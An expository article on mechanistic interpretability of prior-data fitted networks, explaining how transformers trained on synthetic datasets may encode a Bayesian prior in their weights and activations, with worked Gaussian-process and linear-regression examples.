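# Where a transformer that learns in context represents its prior: the evidence from mechanistic interpretability

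## What an in-context Bayesian learner is, and what representing a prior could mean

An in-context Bayesian learner is a trained neural network that takes a whole dataset as input and, with its weights fixed, makes predictions for new labels roughly matching those of Bayesian inference. Bayesian inference starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible explanations of the data, chosen before seeing the data. Bayes' rule then reweights each explanation by how probable it makes the data, which gives the posterior. Averaging the explanations' predictions under the posterior gives the posterior predictive distribution, which assigns probabilities to the next label. For most priors, nobody can compute this average exactly, and the standard approximations start from scratch on every new dataset.

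Prior-data fitted networks (PFNs) avoid the repeated work. A PFN is a transformer, the architecture behind large language models. Its designers choose a prior and train the network on a very large number of synthetic datasets drawn from it. The trained network can then take in a new dataset and return predictions in a single pass. Two networks with the same architecture but different training priors will generally make different predictions from the same data, so training must leave some trace of the prior inside the network. Finding where that trace is and what form it takes is a task for mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained network's weights and internal activity produce its outputs.

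### Training on samples from a prior

*Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced prior-data fitted networks (PFNs), whose training requires only samples from the prior. A program draws a synthetic dataset and splits it into a context, which keeps its labels, and query points, whose labels the network has to predict. The network reads the context and a query point and outputs a probability distribution over the missing label. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true label. After gradient descent adjusts the weights, the program draws a new dataset and the cycle repeats, so the network cannot lower its loss by memorising old examples. Müller and colleagues also varied the size of the context between datasets, down to zero examples, where the correct prediction is the prior's distribution over labels.

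Nothing in this loop computes a posterior, and yet the lowest possible loss belongs to the exact posterior predictive distribution. To see why, fix a context D and a query input x. The program first drew an explanation from the prior, and then drew both the context and the hidden label from that explanation. So across all the synthetic datasets that happen to contain this D and this x, the hidden label follows p(y | x, D), the posterior predictive distribution, by definition. Each training label is one sample from the right answer. Write q(y | x, D) for the network's output. Averaged over everything the program generates, the loss splits into two parts:

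E[−log q(y | x, D)] = E[H(p(· | x, D))] + E[KL(p(· | x, D) ‖ q(· | x, D))]

H is the entropy of the exact answer, the uncertainty that remains even for a perfect statistician who has seen the context. Changing the weights does not affect H. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. It is never negative and is zero only when they are the same. Lowering the loss therefore means moving q towards p.

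The proof covers only contexts that the prior can produce, and it assumes that some setting of the weights makes q equal to p. Nagler (2023), in *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, points out that a real network normally has no such setting, and that training stops short of the optimum. The average loss also weights each kind of dataset by its probability under the prior, so a network can predict badly on a rare kind with almost no increase in its loss. Most priors favour simple functions, as Müller, Reuter and colleagues (2025) note in *Position*, so most of the training effort goes into simple datasets. The learned prior, which is the one implied by the finished network's predictions, may therefore differ from the training prior, which is the distribution from which the program drew its datasets.

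The same argument works for targets other than labels. *Fitting Bayesian stable isotope mixing models in under a second* (2026) trains a network on pairs of a dataset and the parameters that generated it, such as the proportions of different foods in an animal's diet, so the optimum is the posterior over those parameters. An ordinary PFN is never given the parameters. If it computes anything like a posterior over them while making its prediction, it does so only because that lowers the prediction loss.

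One small part of the prior can be read directly. For numerical labels, the network of Müller, Hollmann and colleagues outputs a histogram, and its designers used a large sample of synthetic data to set the borders of the bars so that every bar has the same prior probability. These borders reflect only the overall distribution of labels. They leave out how labels at different inputs are related, which is the part of the prior needed to predict a label from the labels at other inputs.

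### Gaussian processes and their kernels

Gaussian processes are a convenient test of a PFN because they are priors over functions for which exact predictions exist. Under a Gaussian process, the values of a random function at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. If the mean is zero, one object fixes everything else: the kernel k(x, x′), which gives the covariance between the function's values at x and x′. In *The Kernel Cookbook*, Duvenaud writes that the choice of kernel determines almost all of the model's generalisation properties. Given context inputs X with labels y, and noise of variance v on each label, the mean prediction at a new input x is

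k(x, X) [k(X, X) + vI]⁻¹ y

where k(X, X) is the table of covariances between context inputs and I is the identity matrix. The prediction is a weighted sum of the observed labels, and the kernel sets the weights.

The most common kernel is the squared exponential, exp(−(x − x′)²/2ℓ²). The lengthscale ℓ controls how far apart two inputs must be before their labels stop resembling each other. A random function with this kernel crosses zero from below 1/(2πℓ) times per unit of input, on average (Rasmussen and Williams, 2006, *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*). A lengthscale of 0.1 gives about 1.6 such crossings per unit, and a lengthscale of 0.6 gives about one every four units.

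The squared exponential kernel is stationary, meaning that it depends only on the difference τ = x − x′ and not on where the two inputs lie. Bochner's theorem characterises such kernels: under mild conditions, a function of τ is a valid stationary kernel exactly when it is the Fourier transform of a non-negative measure over frequencies. When that measure has a density S(s), called the spectral density, a real-valued kernel takes the form

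k(τ) = ∫ S(s) cos(2πsτ) ds

and the inverse transform recovers S from k, so the two carry the same information. Setting τ to zero shows what S means. The variance k(0) is the integral of S, and S divides that variance among frequencies. For the squared exponential kernel, S is a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation 1/(2πℓ). A short lengthscale thus spreads the variance over a wide band of frequencies, and a long one confines it to slow variation.

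Wilson and Adams (2013), in *Gaussian Process Kernels for Pattern Discovery and Extrapolation*, worked in the other direction. They wrote down a spectral density as a mixture of bell curves centred wherever one likes, and then transformed it into a kernel. A single bell curve with centre μ and standard deviation σ, mirrored at −μ because spectral densities are symmetric, gives

k(τ) = exp(−2π²σ²τ²) cos(2πμτ)

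The full spectral-mixture kernel is a weighted sum of such terms, and with enough of them it can approximate any stationary kernel to any desired accuracy.

A narrow peak at 2 Hz, with inputs in seconds and σ = 0.1 Hz, gives a kernel that is a slowly damped cosine with a period of 1/μ = 0.5 seconds. Two labels half a period apart, at τ = 0.25, have a correlation of about −0.99, so one is nearly the negative of the other. The correlation is 0.95 after a full period, 0.45 after 2 seconds (four periods), and below 0.01 after 5 seconds. With a wider peak of σ = 1 Hz, the correlation one period apart is only 0.007, so hardly any of the periodicity survives a single cycle. Anyone who has the kernel can work all of this out from μ and σ. Sharma, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Spectral Structures in Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, use the same correspondence to look for frequency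 information inside PFNs.

### The parts of a transformer

The original PFN uses linear layers to turn each context example's input and label into two vectors, then adds them. For a query point, it uses only the input. The resulting vector starts the residual stream at that position, a running vector to which every later layer adds its output. Attention layers move information between positions, and the feed-forward layers that alternate with them process each position separately.

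Within an attention layer, three weight matrices convert the residual stream at a position into a query vector Q, a key vector K and a value vector V. (The query vector has nothing special to do with query points; context examples have one too.) The layer compares the query vector at one position with the keys at the positions it may draw on, and turns the matches into weights that sum to one:

wᵢ = exp(Q·Kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(Q·Kⱼ/√d)

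Here d is the number of coordinates in a key. The attention output is the weighted sum of the value vectors, Σᵢ wᵢVᵢ. The layer usually applies one more linear map to this sum, then adds the result to the residual stream. Most layers run several of these operations, called heads, in parallel.

Müller, Hollmann and colleagues let context examples attend to one another and let query points attend to the context, but not to other query points. They left out positional encodings, which language models use to mark word order, because the order of rows in a dataset should not matter. Large PFNs for tables have more complex architectures. According to Prior Labs' technical report *TabPFN-3* (2026), TabPFN versions 2 to 2.6 alternate between attention across rows and attention across columns, while version 3 first compresses each row into one vector.

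The attention formula limits what such a network can do. Attention weights sum to one, so averaging ten identical value vectors gives the same result as having just one. Müller, Reuter and colleagues trained a PFN of the original design on coin flips, drawing a new bias for each dataset, and then gave it contexts containing only heads. It could not match the posterior because it could not count the heads. With a uniform prior on the bias, the correct probability of another head is 2/3 after one head and 11/12 after ten. The network failed because of its architecture, despite a simple prior and unlimited training data, so a wrong prediction does not by itself show that a network has learned the wrong prior.

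A transformer's weights include the matrices that produce queries, keys and values, and those in the feed-forward layers. They stay the same once training ends. The vectors they produce, including the attention outputs and the residual stream, are activations, which the network computes anew for each context. A prior is by definition the same for every context, while what the network infers about a dataset varies with the context.

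### Three meanings of representing a prior

The difference is easiest to see with a prior that has two levels. In one experiment, Müller, Hollmann and colleagues drew a lengthscale for each dataset from a gamma distribution with shape 3 and rate 6, whose mean is 0.5, and then drew a function from a Gaussian process with that lengthscale. They also drew the noise level and output scale at random. Exact prediction is no longer possible under this prior, because it requires averaging over every lengthscale, but a version with only two lengthscales is simple enough to work through by hand.

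Suppose the program tosses a fair coin to choose ℓ = 0.1 or ℓ = 1, and then draws a function with a squared exponential kernel, variance 1 and no noise. The context has two examples, at x = 0 and x = 0.2, both with label 1. A function with lengthscale 1 usually changes little over so short a distance, so this pair of labels is about 7.3 times as probable under ℓ = 1 as under ℓ = 0.1. The posterior probability of ℓ = 1 is therefore 0.88. At x = 0.4, the predicted mean is 0.96 under ℓ = 1 and 0.12 under ℓ = 0.1, and weighting these by the posterior gives 0.86. If the second label had been −1 instead, nearly all the posterior probability would have gone to ℓ = 0.1.

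The program chooses the lengthscale for both contexts by flipping the same fair coin, and this distribution over lengthscales is part of the prior. The lengthscale inferred from one context and its posterior probability of 0.88 are context properties rather than parts of the prior, because they differ between contexts and the network has to infer them. Changing the prior means changing the program. If the program chose the long lengthscale only one time in ten, its posterior probability given the original context would fall from 0.88 to 0.45, and the mean prediction at x = 0.4 would fall from 0.86 to 0.50. A network trained on that program should therefore make a different prediction from the same data.

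The claim that a network "represents its prior" could be about its weights. Training with the fair coin leaves the weights in one state, and training with the biased coin leaves them in another. The representation is whatever difference between the two states changes 0.88 to 0.45, and it is present for every context, including an empty one. The weak version of the claim, that the weights depend on the training data, is trivial. The more interesting version is that the prior occupies an identifiable part of the weights in a form one could read or edit. Proofs that suitable weights exist show that this is possible, but they don't show that training finds such weights.

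A second reading concerns activations. A direction in the residual stream might track the lengthscale of the context, or the posterior probability of the long lengthscale, and shift when the context changes. Finding one would help explain how the network works, but the direction would represent a property of the context. An activation that tracked only a best guess at the lengthscale would reveal little about the coin. A calibrated posterior would be more useful, because an experimenter who knows the likelihood ratio can divide it out to recover the prior odds. For example, posterior odds of 7.3 to 1 divided by a likelihood ratio of 7.3 give even prior odds. This method fails if the posterior is badly calibrated.

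It is also possible that nothing inside the network corresponds to a lengthscale or a probability, and that its predictions only match those it would make if it used a prior. A sufficiently flexible function from contexts to predictions could return 0.86 in the example without computing 0.88. When Müller, Hollmann and colleagues trained a PFN on a Gaussian process with a fixed lengthscale, the PFN's means and confidence intervals were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones, but many different internal mechanisms could produce that behaviour. Nagler describes a PFN without any Bayesian language, as a predictor with many tuning parameters that pre-training sets so that it does well on a range of tasks. In this account, the "prior" is just a name for that range.

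Nagler's account matters most outside the conditions of training. The first TabPFN was trained on contexts of between 1 and 1,023 examples, but its accuracy kept improving on larger ones. The proof about the training loss does not cover these larger contexts, and Nagler sees no reason to believe that the network behaves there like the posterior predictive distribution of any prior, even an implicit one. If Nagler is right, a network's "learned prior" may be well defined only for some context sizes.

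The word "kernel" can be ambiguous in the same way. A two-level prior has a covariance function, which is the average of the individual kernels over the distribution of lengthscales. Rasmussen and Williams show, for example, that averaging squared exponential kernels over a gamma distribution of inverse squared lengthscales gives the rational quadratic kernel. But a Gaussian process with the averaged kernel is not the two-level prior, because conditioning it on data does not update a distribution over lengthscales. In the fair-coin example it would predict 0.65 at x = 0.4, where the two-level prior gives 0.86. The averaged kernel is a property of the prior, whereas a kernel that someone extracts from a network's activations on one dataset is at best the kernel that suits that dataset.

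### Priors that users cannot read

These distinctions matter in practice because PFNs are widely used. Prior Labs reports more than three million downloads of TabPFN from the main Python package repository and over 200 published applications. The company trained TabPFN-3 only on synthetic data, so the assumptions built into the model come from the program that generated the data, the architecture and the training procedure.

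*TabPFN* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes that program, for TabPFN version 2, as a source of about 130 million datasets, each drawn from a random structural causal model. Such a model is a directed graph in which every variable is a function of its parents plus some noise. For TabPFN, the functions can be neural networks or decision trees. Sampling from this prior is easy, but nobody has a short formula for how much probability it gives to, say, smooth or periodic functions. Müller, Reuter and colleagues concede that PFNs "hide the latent from the user", where the latent is the unobserved explanation behind a dataset, and that users can access the model's internal posterior only through its predictions. They list how PFNs process priors internally as a topic still to explore.

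The user of a Gaussian process can plot the kernel, see that it has a period of 0.5 seconds, and replace it if that assumption looks wrong. In a PFN, according to Sharma and colleagues, the corresponding structure is absorbed into the weights and activations. Looking for it in the classification version of TabPFN-3 means searching a model with 53 million parameters.

The prior also covers quantities its designers did not have in mind. *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026) points out that a distribution over synthetic datasets induces an implicit prior on anything that can be computed from them, including the effect of a treatment. If that implicit prior differs from the process behind the real data, it can bias the estimated effect.

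## Proofs about where a prior can sit in the weights

One kind of transformer is small enough that theorists have worked out its trained weights exactly, and part of the prior can be read from them. The network has a single attention layer and no feed-forward layer. It also lacks the softmax, the step that makes attention weights sum to one, so each context example contributes in proportion to how well it matches the query. Larger networks don't allow such an exact solution, so theorists have mostly written down weights by hand and proved that a transformer with these weights would make the right predictions.

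### One layer of linear attention

The exact solution comes from Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, and from Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*. In both papers the network's task is linear regression. Each synthetic dataset has its own slope vector w, drawn from a standard normal distribution. The inputs come from a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance matrix Λ, and the labels are w·x, without noise. The network outputs one number for the query point x_q, and the loss is the squared error, so the ideal output is the posterior mean. With n examples in each context, the lowest loss this network can reach belongs to the prediction

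ŷ = x_qᵀ M (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢyᵢ, with M = [(1 + 1/n)Λ + (tr(Λ)/n) I]⁻¹

Here tr(Λ) is the sum of the input variances. The average of xᵢyᵢ is Λw in expectation, so multiplying it by Λ⁻¹ would recover the slopes. M is close to Λ⁻¹ when n is large. When n is small, the average is a noisy estimate, so the extra terms shrink the prediction towards zero. Ahn and colleagues describe the computation as one step of preconditioned gradient descent. A first gradient step from w = 0 would move the slopes in the direction of the average, and M rescales that step.

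Ahn and colleagues proved that these weights are a global minimum of the loss. Zhang and colleagues proved that gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps, converges to them from a suitable random start.

### What a single weight reveals about the prior

Neither result shows much of the prior over slopes, since the slope variance is always 1 and there is no noise. Both are easy to add when the input is a single number. Let the input have variance λ, the slope variance τ² and the noise variance σ², all with mean zero. Write S for the average of xᵢyᵢ. The network predicts γ·x_q·S, and the only question is which γ minimises the expected value of (γS − w)². Setting the derivative to zero gives γ = E[wS]/E[S²]. The numerator is λτ². The denominator is τ²λ²(1 + 2/n) + λσ²/n, where the 2/n comes from the random variation in the squared inputs. Dividing one by the other,

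γ = 1 / [λ(1 + 2/n) + σ²/(nτ²)]

When σ² = 0, this is the one-dimensional case of M. The table gives γ for four training distributions, all with ten examples per context.

| Input variance λ | Slope variance τ² | Noise variance σ² | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| 1.83 | 1 | 0 | 0.45 |

The first two rows differ only in the prior over slopes. A prior that favours small slopes lowers the trained weight from 0.77 to 0.45. But the last three distributions all produce 0.45, so someone who inspected the weight could not tell which distribution the network was trained on.

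Comparison with the exact Bayesian answer shows that this ambiguity has two different causes. The exact posterior mean is

ŷ = x_q S / [A + σ²/(nτ²)], with A = (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢ²

This formula also depends on the noise and the slope variance only through their ratio. The second and third rows of the table have the same ratio, so the optimal point predictions are the same under both. The full predictive distributions differ, though. With A = 1 and x_q = 1, the variance of the next label is 1.05 for the second row and 0.105 for the third. A network that outputs a whole distribution, as PFNs do, must therefore store something that distinguishes these two priors.

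The fourth row differs because the input variance λ does not appear in the exact formula. A Bayesian predicting labels from given inputs does not need to know the distribution of inputs, and computes A from the context. One layer of linear attention cannot divide by A, so it learns a fixed substitute for A, λ(1 + 2/n). The weight therefore mostly encodes a fact about the training inputs.

The substitution makes predictions less accurate. For the first row, the mean squared error in predicting w·x_q is 0.23, against 0.11 for the exact estimator. For the second row, where the prediction depends more on the prior, the errors are 0.055 and 0.052. The loss of accuracy is larger outside the training conditions. With unlimited examples, the first network's prediction converges to 0.77 times the right answer, while the exact estimator converges to the right answer. If the inputs have four times their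 training variance, the same network overshoots by a factor of about three. Zhang and colleagues proved that linear attention remains brittle under such shifts even after training on contexts with varied input distributions. In their experiments, larger nonlinear transformers were more robust.

The weight also contains no information about the shape of the prior, because the derivation of γ used only the mean and variance of the slope. A program that set the slope to +1 or −1 by tossing a coin would produce the same 0.77 as the first row, although the exact estimator for that program, x_q·tanh(nS/σ²), is not linear in the labels.

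Anyone reading γ from a real network also has to multiply two trained weights, one from the value matrix and one from the combined key and query matrices. Doubling one and halving the other leaves every prediction unchanged. In the setup of Zhang and colleagues, both weights end up at the square root of γ, about 0.88 for the first row, because of how they are initialised.

With several inputs the weights reveal rather more. If the slopes have prior covariance C, the same calculation gives

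M = [(1 + 1/n)Λ + ((tr(CΛ) + σ²)/n) C⁻¹]⁻¹

With two independent inputs of variance 1, ten examples, noise variance 1, and prior slope variances of 1 and 0.1, M is diagonal with entries 0.76 and 0.31. The network shrinks its estimate much more along the second input, whose slope has the smaller prior variance. An experimenter who knew Λ and n could recover C from M, except for its overall scale, because multiplying C and the noise variance by the same factor leaves M unchanged. An experimenter who didn't know Λ could easily confuse it with C. Ahn and colleagues analysed deeper networks with input covariance Σ and slope covariance Σ⁻¹, and found critical points, where the gradient of the loss is zero, whose weights contain Σ⁻¹. In that set-up, Σ⁻¹ is both the inverse input covariance, which is how they interpret it, and the prior covariance of the slopes.

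### From kernel smoothing to Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process prior needs a kernel, and softmax attention already resembles one. Tsai, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Transformer Dissection*, described attention as a kernel smoother, a method that predicts with a weighted average of the observed values and gives more weight to similar inputs:

ŷ(x) = Σᵢ k(x, xᵢ)yᵢ / Σⱼ k(x, xⱼ)

If the queries and keys produce the attention score −(x − xᵢ)²/2ℓ², the exponentials in the softmax are exactly the squared exponential kernel with lengthscale ℓ, and the query and key matrices encode the lengthscale. The formula also resembles the attention-weighted vote that researchers later found in TabPFN.

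A smoother is still a poor substitute for a Gaussian process. In the earlier context, the labels at x = 0 and x = 0.2 are both 1. Any weighted average of two ones is 1, so the smoother predicts 1 at x = 0.4 whatever the lengthscale. The Gaussian process predicts 0.96 for ℓ = 1 and 0.12 for ℓ = 0.1, because it returns to its prior mean of zero away from the data and discounts examples that repeat one another. Both effects come from the matrix inverse in the exact formula, which a single round of averaging does not compute.

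Several rounds can approximate it. Cheng, Chen and Sra (2023), in *Transformers Implement Functional Gradient Descent to Learn Non-Linear Functions In Context*, gave each layer the job of correcting the errors left by the one before. The prediction starts as f₀ = 0, and each layer updates it by

fₜ₊₁(x) = fₜ(x) + r Σᵢ (yᵢ − fₜ(xᵢ)) k(x, xᵢ)

This is gradient descent on the squared error, carried out on a function instead of a list of parameters. An attention layer can perform the update if its nonlinearity, normally the softmax, equals the kernel k. The key and query matrices are then identity matrices, and the value matrix holds the step size r. Cheng and colleagues proved that the result approaches the Bayes-optimal prediction as layers are added, provided k is also the kernel that generated the labels. In their experiments, accuracy was highest when the nonlinearity matched the generating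 kernel. But the designer builds the kernel into the architecture here, so the theorem shows that a transformer can use a kernel it already has, not how it would acquire one from training data.

### Which weights hold the kernel

Two papers from May 2026 extend this approach to networks closer to a real PFN. Kang, Lee and Cheng (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context*, added label noise and, more importantly, the predictive variance. Their recursion is

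uₜ₊₁(x) = (1 − ησ²)uₜ(x) + η Σᵢ k(x, xᵢ)(yᵢ − uₜ(xᵢ))

where η is the step size and σ² the noise variance. Run on the labels, it converges to the predictive mean. Run on the covariances k(xᵢ, x_q) in place of the labels, it converges to the amount by which the context reduces the variance at the query point. The network runs both versions side by side in separate coordinates of the residual stream. A final feed-forward network turns the mean and variance into a histogram like the one a PFN outputs. For a fixed context, the part of the error due to the attention layers shrinks exponentially with their number.

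Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Can Implement Preconditioned Richardson Iteration for In-Context Gaussian Kernel Regression*, kept the ordinary softmax and ordinary feed-forward layers. They start from the fact that the exact mean prediction is a sum Σᵢ αᵢk(x, xᵢ), whose coefficients α solve the equations (K + σ²I)α = y. K is the table of kernel values between context inputs. Richardson iteration solves such equations by repeatedly adding a fraction of the remaining error. In the version that Yan and colleagues use, one iteration is

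α ← α + η D⁻¹[y − (K + σ²I)α]

D is the diagonal matrix of K's row sums. The preconditioning divides by these sums, as softmax does. When the layer processes context example i, softmax gives example j the weight Kᵢⱼ/Dᵢᵢ. If the value vector of example j holds −αⱼ, the attention output is the i-th entry of −D⁻¹Kα, the only part of the update that depends on other examples. A feed-forward layer computes the rest from numbers stored at position i and writes the new αᵢ into the residual stream.

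To do so, it needs the row sum Dᵢᵢ, which softmax normally discards. Yan and colleagues recover it by adding a dummy example whose match with every other example is zero. In a first attention layer, the dummy receives the weight 1/(1 + Dᵢᵢ), and a feed-forward layer can compute 1/Dᵢᵢ from that weight. The same trick would let attention count identical examples, which the original PFN could not do with its coin flips.

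Two noiseless examples, with inputs 0 and 0.2 and labels 1 and −1, illustrate the iteration when η = 1. For ℓ = 0.1, the kernel value between the two inputs is 0.135 and each row sum is 1.135. The first coefficient goes from 0 to 0.88, then 1.09, then 1.14, and converges to 1.16. The second is always its negative. For ℓ = 1, the kernel value is 0.98, the two equations are nearly identical, and the first coefficient has to reach 50.5. After twelve iterations it is only 11% of that value. So the prior affects how many layers a network needs, as well as the numbers in those layers.

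The two constructions divide the prior among the weights differently.

| Quantity | Kang and colleagues | Yan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the kernel | The attention function, chosen by the designer | The softmax, which yields a squared exponential kernel |
| Lengthscale | The attention function; key and query matrices can rescale it | Query and key matrices, as 1/ℓ |
| Noise variance | An extra linear connection, as −ησ², and the readout | Output weights of feed-forward layers, as ησ² |
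| Current state of the solution | Residual stream | Residual stream |

In both cases the prior consists of constants in the weights, while the partly solved equations are activations that change with the context. If an ordinary transformer works like Yan and colleagues' version, its lengthscale should be in the product of the query and key matrices. Queries and keys affect attention only through their dot products, so the two matrices can change without affecting the predictions as long as their product stays the same, as with the two factors of γ.

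### What training finds

Kang and colleagues say their proof shows only that these mechanisms can exist, and that standard PFN training may not discover them. The evidence from training varies in strength. Cheng and colleagues proved that, under a restriction on the value matrices, their weights are a stationary point of the loss, so gradient descent would not move away from them. In their experiments, training consistently reached those weights, but the networks had the same simplified form as the theory, with the nonlinearity chosen in advance.

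Yan and colleagues trained a more realistic network, a 12-layer transformer in the style of GPT-2, on functions from a Gaussian process with lengthscale 1 and up to 40 context examples. They then fitted a linear probe to each layer to make predictions from its activations. Predictions from deeper layers were closer to the exact Gaussian process mean, and longer contexts needed more layers. To compare more than the error, they also fitted the coefficients α that best reproduced each layer's predictions over 200 query points, and these came to resemble the exact coefficients with depth. Randomly initialised networks showed no such trend, even with freshly fitted probes, so the probes were not producing it.

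In the control most relevant to the prior, Yan and colleagues replaced the squared exponential kernel in the comparison with the arc-cosine kernel. Agreement then rose over the early layers and fell in later ones, while agreement with the training kernel kept rising. This is good evidence that the trained network's predictions reflect the kernel in its training prior. It does not show that the kernel is in the query and key matrices, because the experimenters supplied the kernel themselves and fitted the coefficients to the network's outputs.

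The outputs also don't identify the algorithm. Yan and colleagues compared the layers with five classical solvers, including plain Richardson iteration and conjugate gradients. The late layers resembled the late iterations of all five about equally, because all five converge to the same answer. Two networks could have the same prior and make the same predictions but store the lengthscale in different ways.

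Kang and colleagues tested a consequence of their construction that distinguishes between designs. Without normalised attention, which divides by row sums, the largest usable step size shrinks roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of examples in the context, but a trained weight stays fixed. They trained 32-layer networks on contexts of 64 to 128 examples and tested them on 40 to 200. Outside the training range, the error rose sharply without normalised attention, while performance stayed stable with it. The networks learned their nonzero weights, but the construction determined which weights were zero, so the experiment was more a test of the iterative mechanism than a search for it.

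The result gives a concrete reason for Nagler's doubt about contexts larger than those in training. A network can have the right kernel and noise variance in its weights and still fail on a larger context, because a step size that suited 128 examples makes the iteration diverge. Its predictions may then not correspond to any prior, even though the weights still contain the parts of one. Even with normalisation, the depth that Kang and colleagues prove sufficient for a fixed accuracy grows about linearly with the number of examples.

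### Priors over a shared context variable

All these kernel constructions assume a single known kernel. The two-level prior from the fair-coin example has two kernels, and the network has to infer which one suits the context, as far as a single context allows. A query matrix with a fixed 1/ℓ is therefore not enough. The weights must contain the possible lengthscales and the probability of each.

Kang and colleagues sketch an extension for a finite set of kernels. Separate attention heads would run the recursion for each kernel, and an additional module would compute the posterior probabilities and mix the predictions. In the fair-coin example, one group of heads would predict 0.12 and another 0.96, and the module would weight those predictions by 0.12 and 0.88, respectively. The prior, the coin's even odds, would be a constant inside that module, which would make it easy to find. However,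 they leave the full construction to future work.

In *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*, Raj and Reddy (2026) examine how a network might infer a shared variable over several layers. They return to linear regression, where the variable is the slope vector, and limit how many numbers each layer can pool from the context. Each number is in effect a noisy measurement of the slopes along one direction. A deep network can use its first measurements to choose later ones, whereas a one-layer network has to choose all its measurements in advance.

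This freedom does not help under a Gaussian prior. The uncertainty left after a measurement depends on its direction and not on its result, so the best plan is the same for every context. Raj and Reddy show that a one-layer linear-attention network without feed-forward layers should measure along the leading eigenvectors of the prior covariance, the directions in which the slopes vary most, so a feature of the prior again has a definite place in the weights. When Raj and Reddy trained deep and shallow networks on such a prior, with the same total number of measurements, all performed about equally well.

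They then built a prior for which the best next measurement depends on the results so far. Its 256 possible slope vectors correspond to the endpoints of a binary tree with eight levels of branching. Each of the 255 branching points is one coordinate of the slope vector, and only the eight coordinates on the path to the chosen endpoint are nonzero. The sign of each nonzero coordinate determines which branch comes next. The efficient strategy is to measure the first coordinate, use its sign to choose the second, and so on. At the noise level in Raj and Reddy's calculation, this resolves between five and six levels of the tree, about twice as many as measuring each level with one fixed direction.

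The trained deep network beat a one-layer network with the same measurement budget and similar feed-forward layers, but did not match the hand-designed adaptive strategy. The one-layer network without feed-forward layers did worst. Its optimal weights depend only on the covariance of the slopes, so they would be identical for a Gaussian prior with the same covariance and don't encode the tree's branching structure, which is this prior's most distinctive feature.

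To test whether the deep network was choosing its measurements, Raj and Reddy took the key matrices it had computed for one endpoint and inserted them while it processed a context from another endpoint. In this architecture, a feed-forward layer computes the key matrices anew for each context. The swap caused large errors when the two paths separated near the root and the insertion began in an early layer, but it had almost no effect for neighbouring endpoints or late insertions. This is causal evidence that intermediate results influence the later layers, but the experiment swaps only information about the current context. The tree itself must be in the trained weights, probably spread over the feed-forward layers that turn each partial path into the next measurement, and no single matrix there has to look like a prior.

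## Measuring the prior from predictions alone

An experimenter can choose contexts and read a network's outputs to measure much of the prior its predictions imply, without examining its weights or activations. These measurements cannot show where the network represents its prior, but any account of where it does must be consistent with them.

### Drawing functions from an empty context

With no context examples, the ideal prediction is the prior predictive distribution, which is the prior's distribution over labels at the query input. This distribution alone gives little information about the prior. In the fair-coin example with lengthscales 0.1 and 1, it is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 at every input, and it would be identical if the program always chose the same lengthscale.

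What the prior assumes about the relation between labels appears only when several labels are drawn together. The original PFN predicts each query point separately, so the experimenter has to build a joint draw one label at a time. First draw y₁ from the prediction at x₁ with an empty context. Then add that example to the context, draw y₂ from the prediction at x₂, and continue. Leaving the inputs out of the notation, the chain rule of probability gives

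p(y₁, …, yₙ) = p(y₁) p(y₂ | y₁) ⋯ p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

If every prediction is exact, the finished list of labels is one random function from the prior, observed at the chosen inputs.

Averaging the product yᵢyⱼ over many such draws estimates the covariance between the labels at xᵢ and xⱼ. At two almost identical inputs this covariance is k(0), while the variance of a single label is k(0) + σ², so the difference between them gives the noise variance. In the fair-coin example, the covariance between labels at 0 and 0.2 is 0.56, halfway between the values for the two lengthscales. A Gaussian process with the averaged kernel would also give 0.56, but other statistics of the draws distinguish the two priors. For example, the average of y₁²y₂² is 1.98 under the two-level prior and 1.62 under the averaged kernel. More directly, the experimenter can estimate a lengthscale from each drawn function.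 Under the two-level prior, about half the estimates should be near 0.1 and half near 1.

Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, applied this idea, known as predictive Monte Carlo, to small transformers with simpler priors. One had trained on coin flips whose bias came from a uniform distribution. Each run from an empty context produced a long sequence of simulated flips, and the fraction of heads served as one draw of the bias. The fractions closely followed the uniform prior. When the runs started from 32 flips with five heads, they followed the exact posterior. (Finite runs blur the result a little: with 100 flips, even a coin known to be fair gives fractions with a standard deviation of 0.05.)

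Their regression experiment is more informative because it had two candidate priors, a finite list of slope vectors and the normal distribution they came from. The researchers drew eight slope vectors once and used one of them in every training dataset. Slopes fitted to the network's own sampled labels clustered near those eight vectors instead of spreading out like the normal distribution, so the method recovered the prior of the training program. As the number of slope vectors grew, the network's posterior moved towards the one implied by the normal distribution. The training program still used a finite list, so the learned prior had departed from the training prior. Draws from an empty context could hardly have revealed this difference, since a long list of normal draws looks much like the normal distribution.

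Comparing point predictions is a weaker test, because different priors can give the same mean. Aswadi and colleagues give an example with two slopes and a single observation, where a Gaussian prior and a prior with extra probability near zero have the same posterior mean. At one query point both predict a mean of 0, but one predictive distribution has a single peak and the other has two.

### Where sampling fails

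The method needs a network that predicts well from very small contexts, and the first TabPFN was never trained on an empty one. In *TabMGP*, Ng, Fong and colleagues (2025) note that TabPFN needs a few initial observations before its predictions become reliable, and they began their checks from 100 examples. Sampling from that point gives draws from the posterior given those 100 examples, so it no longer shows the prior directly.

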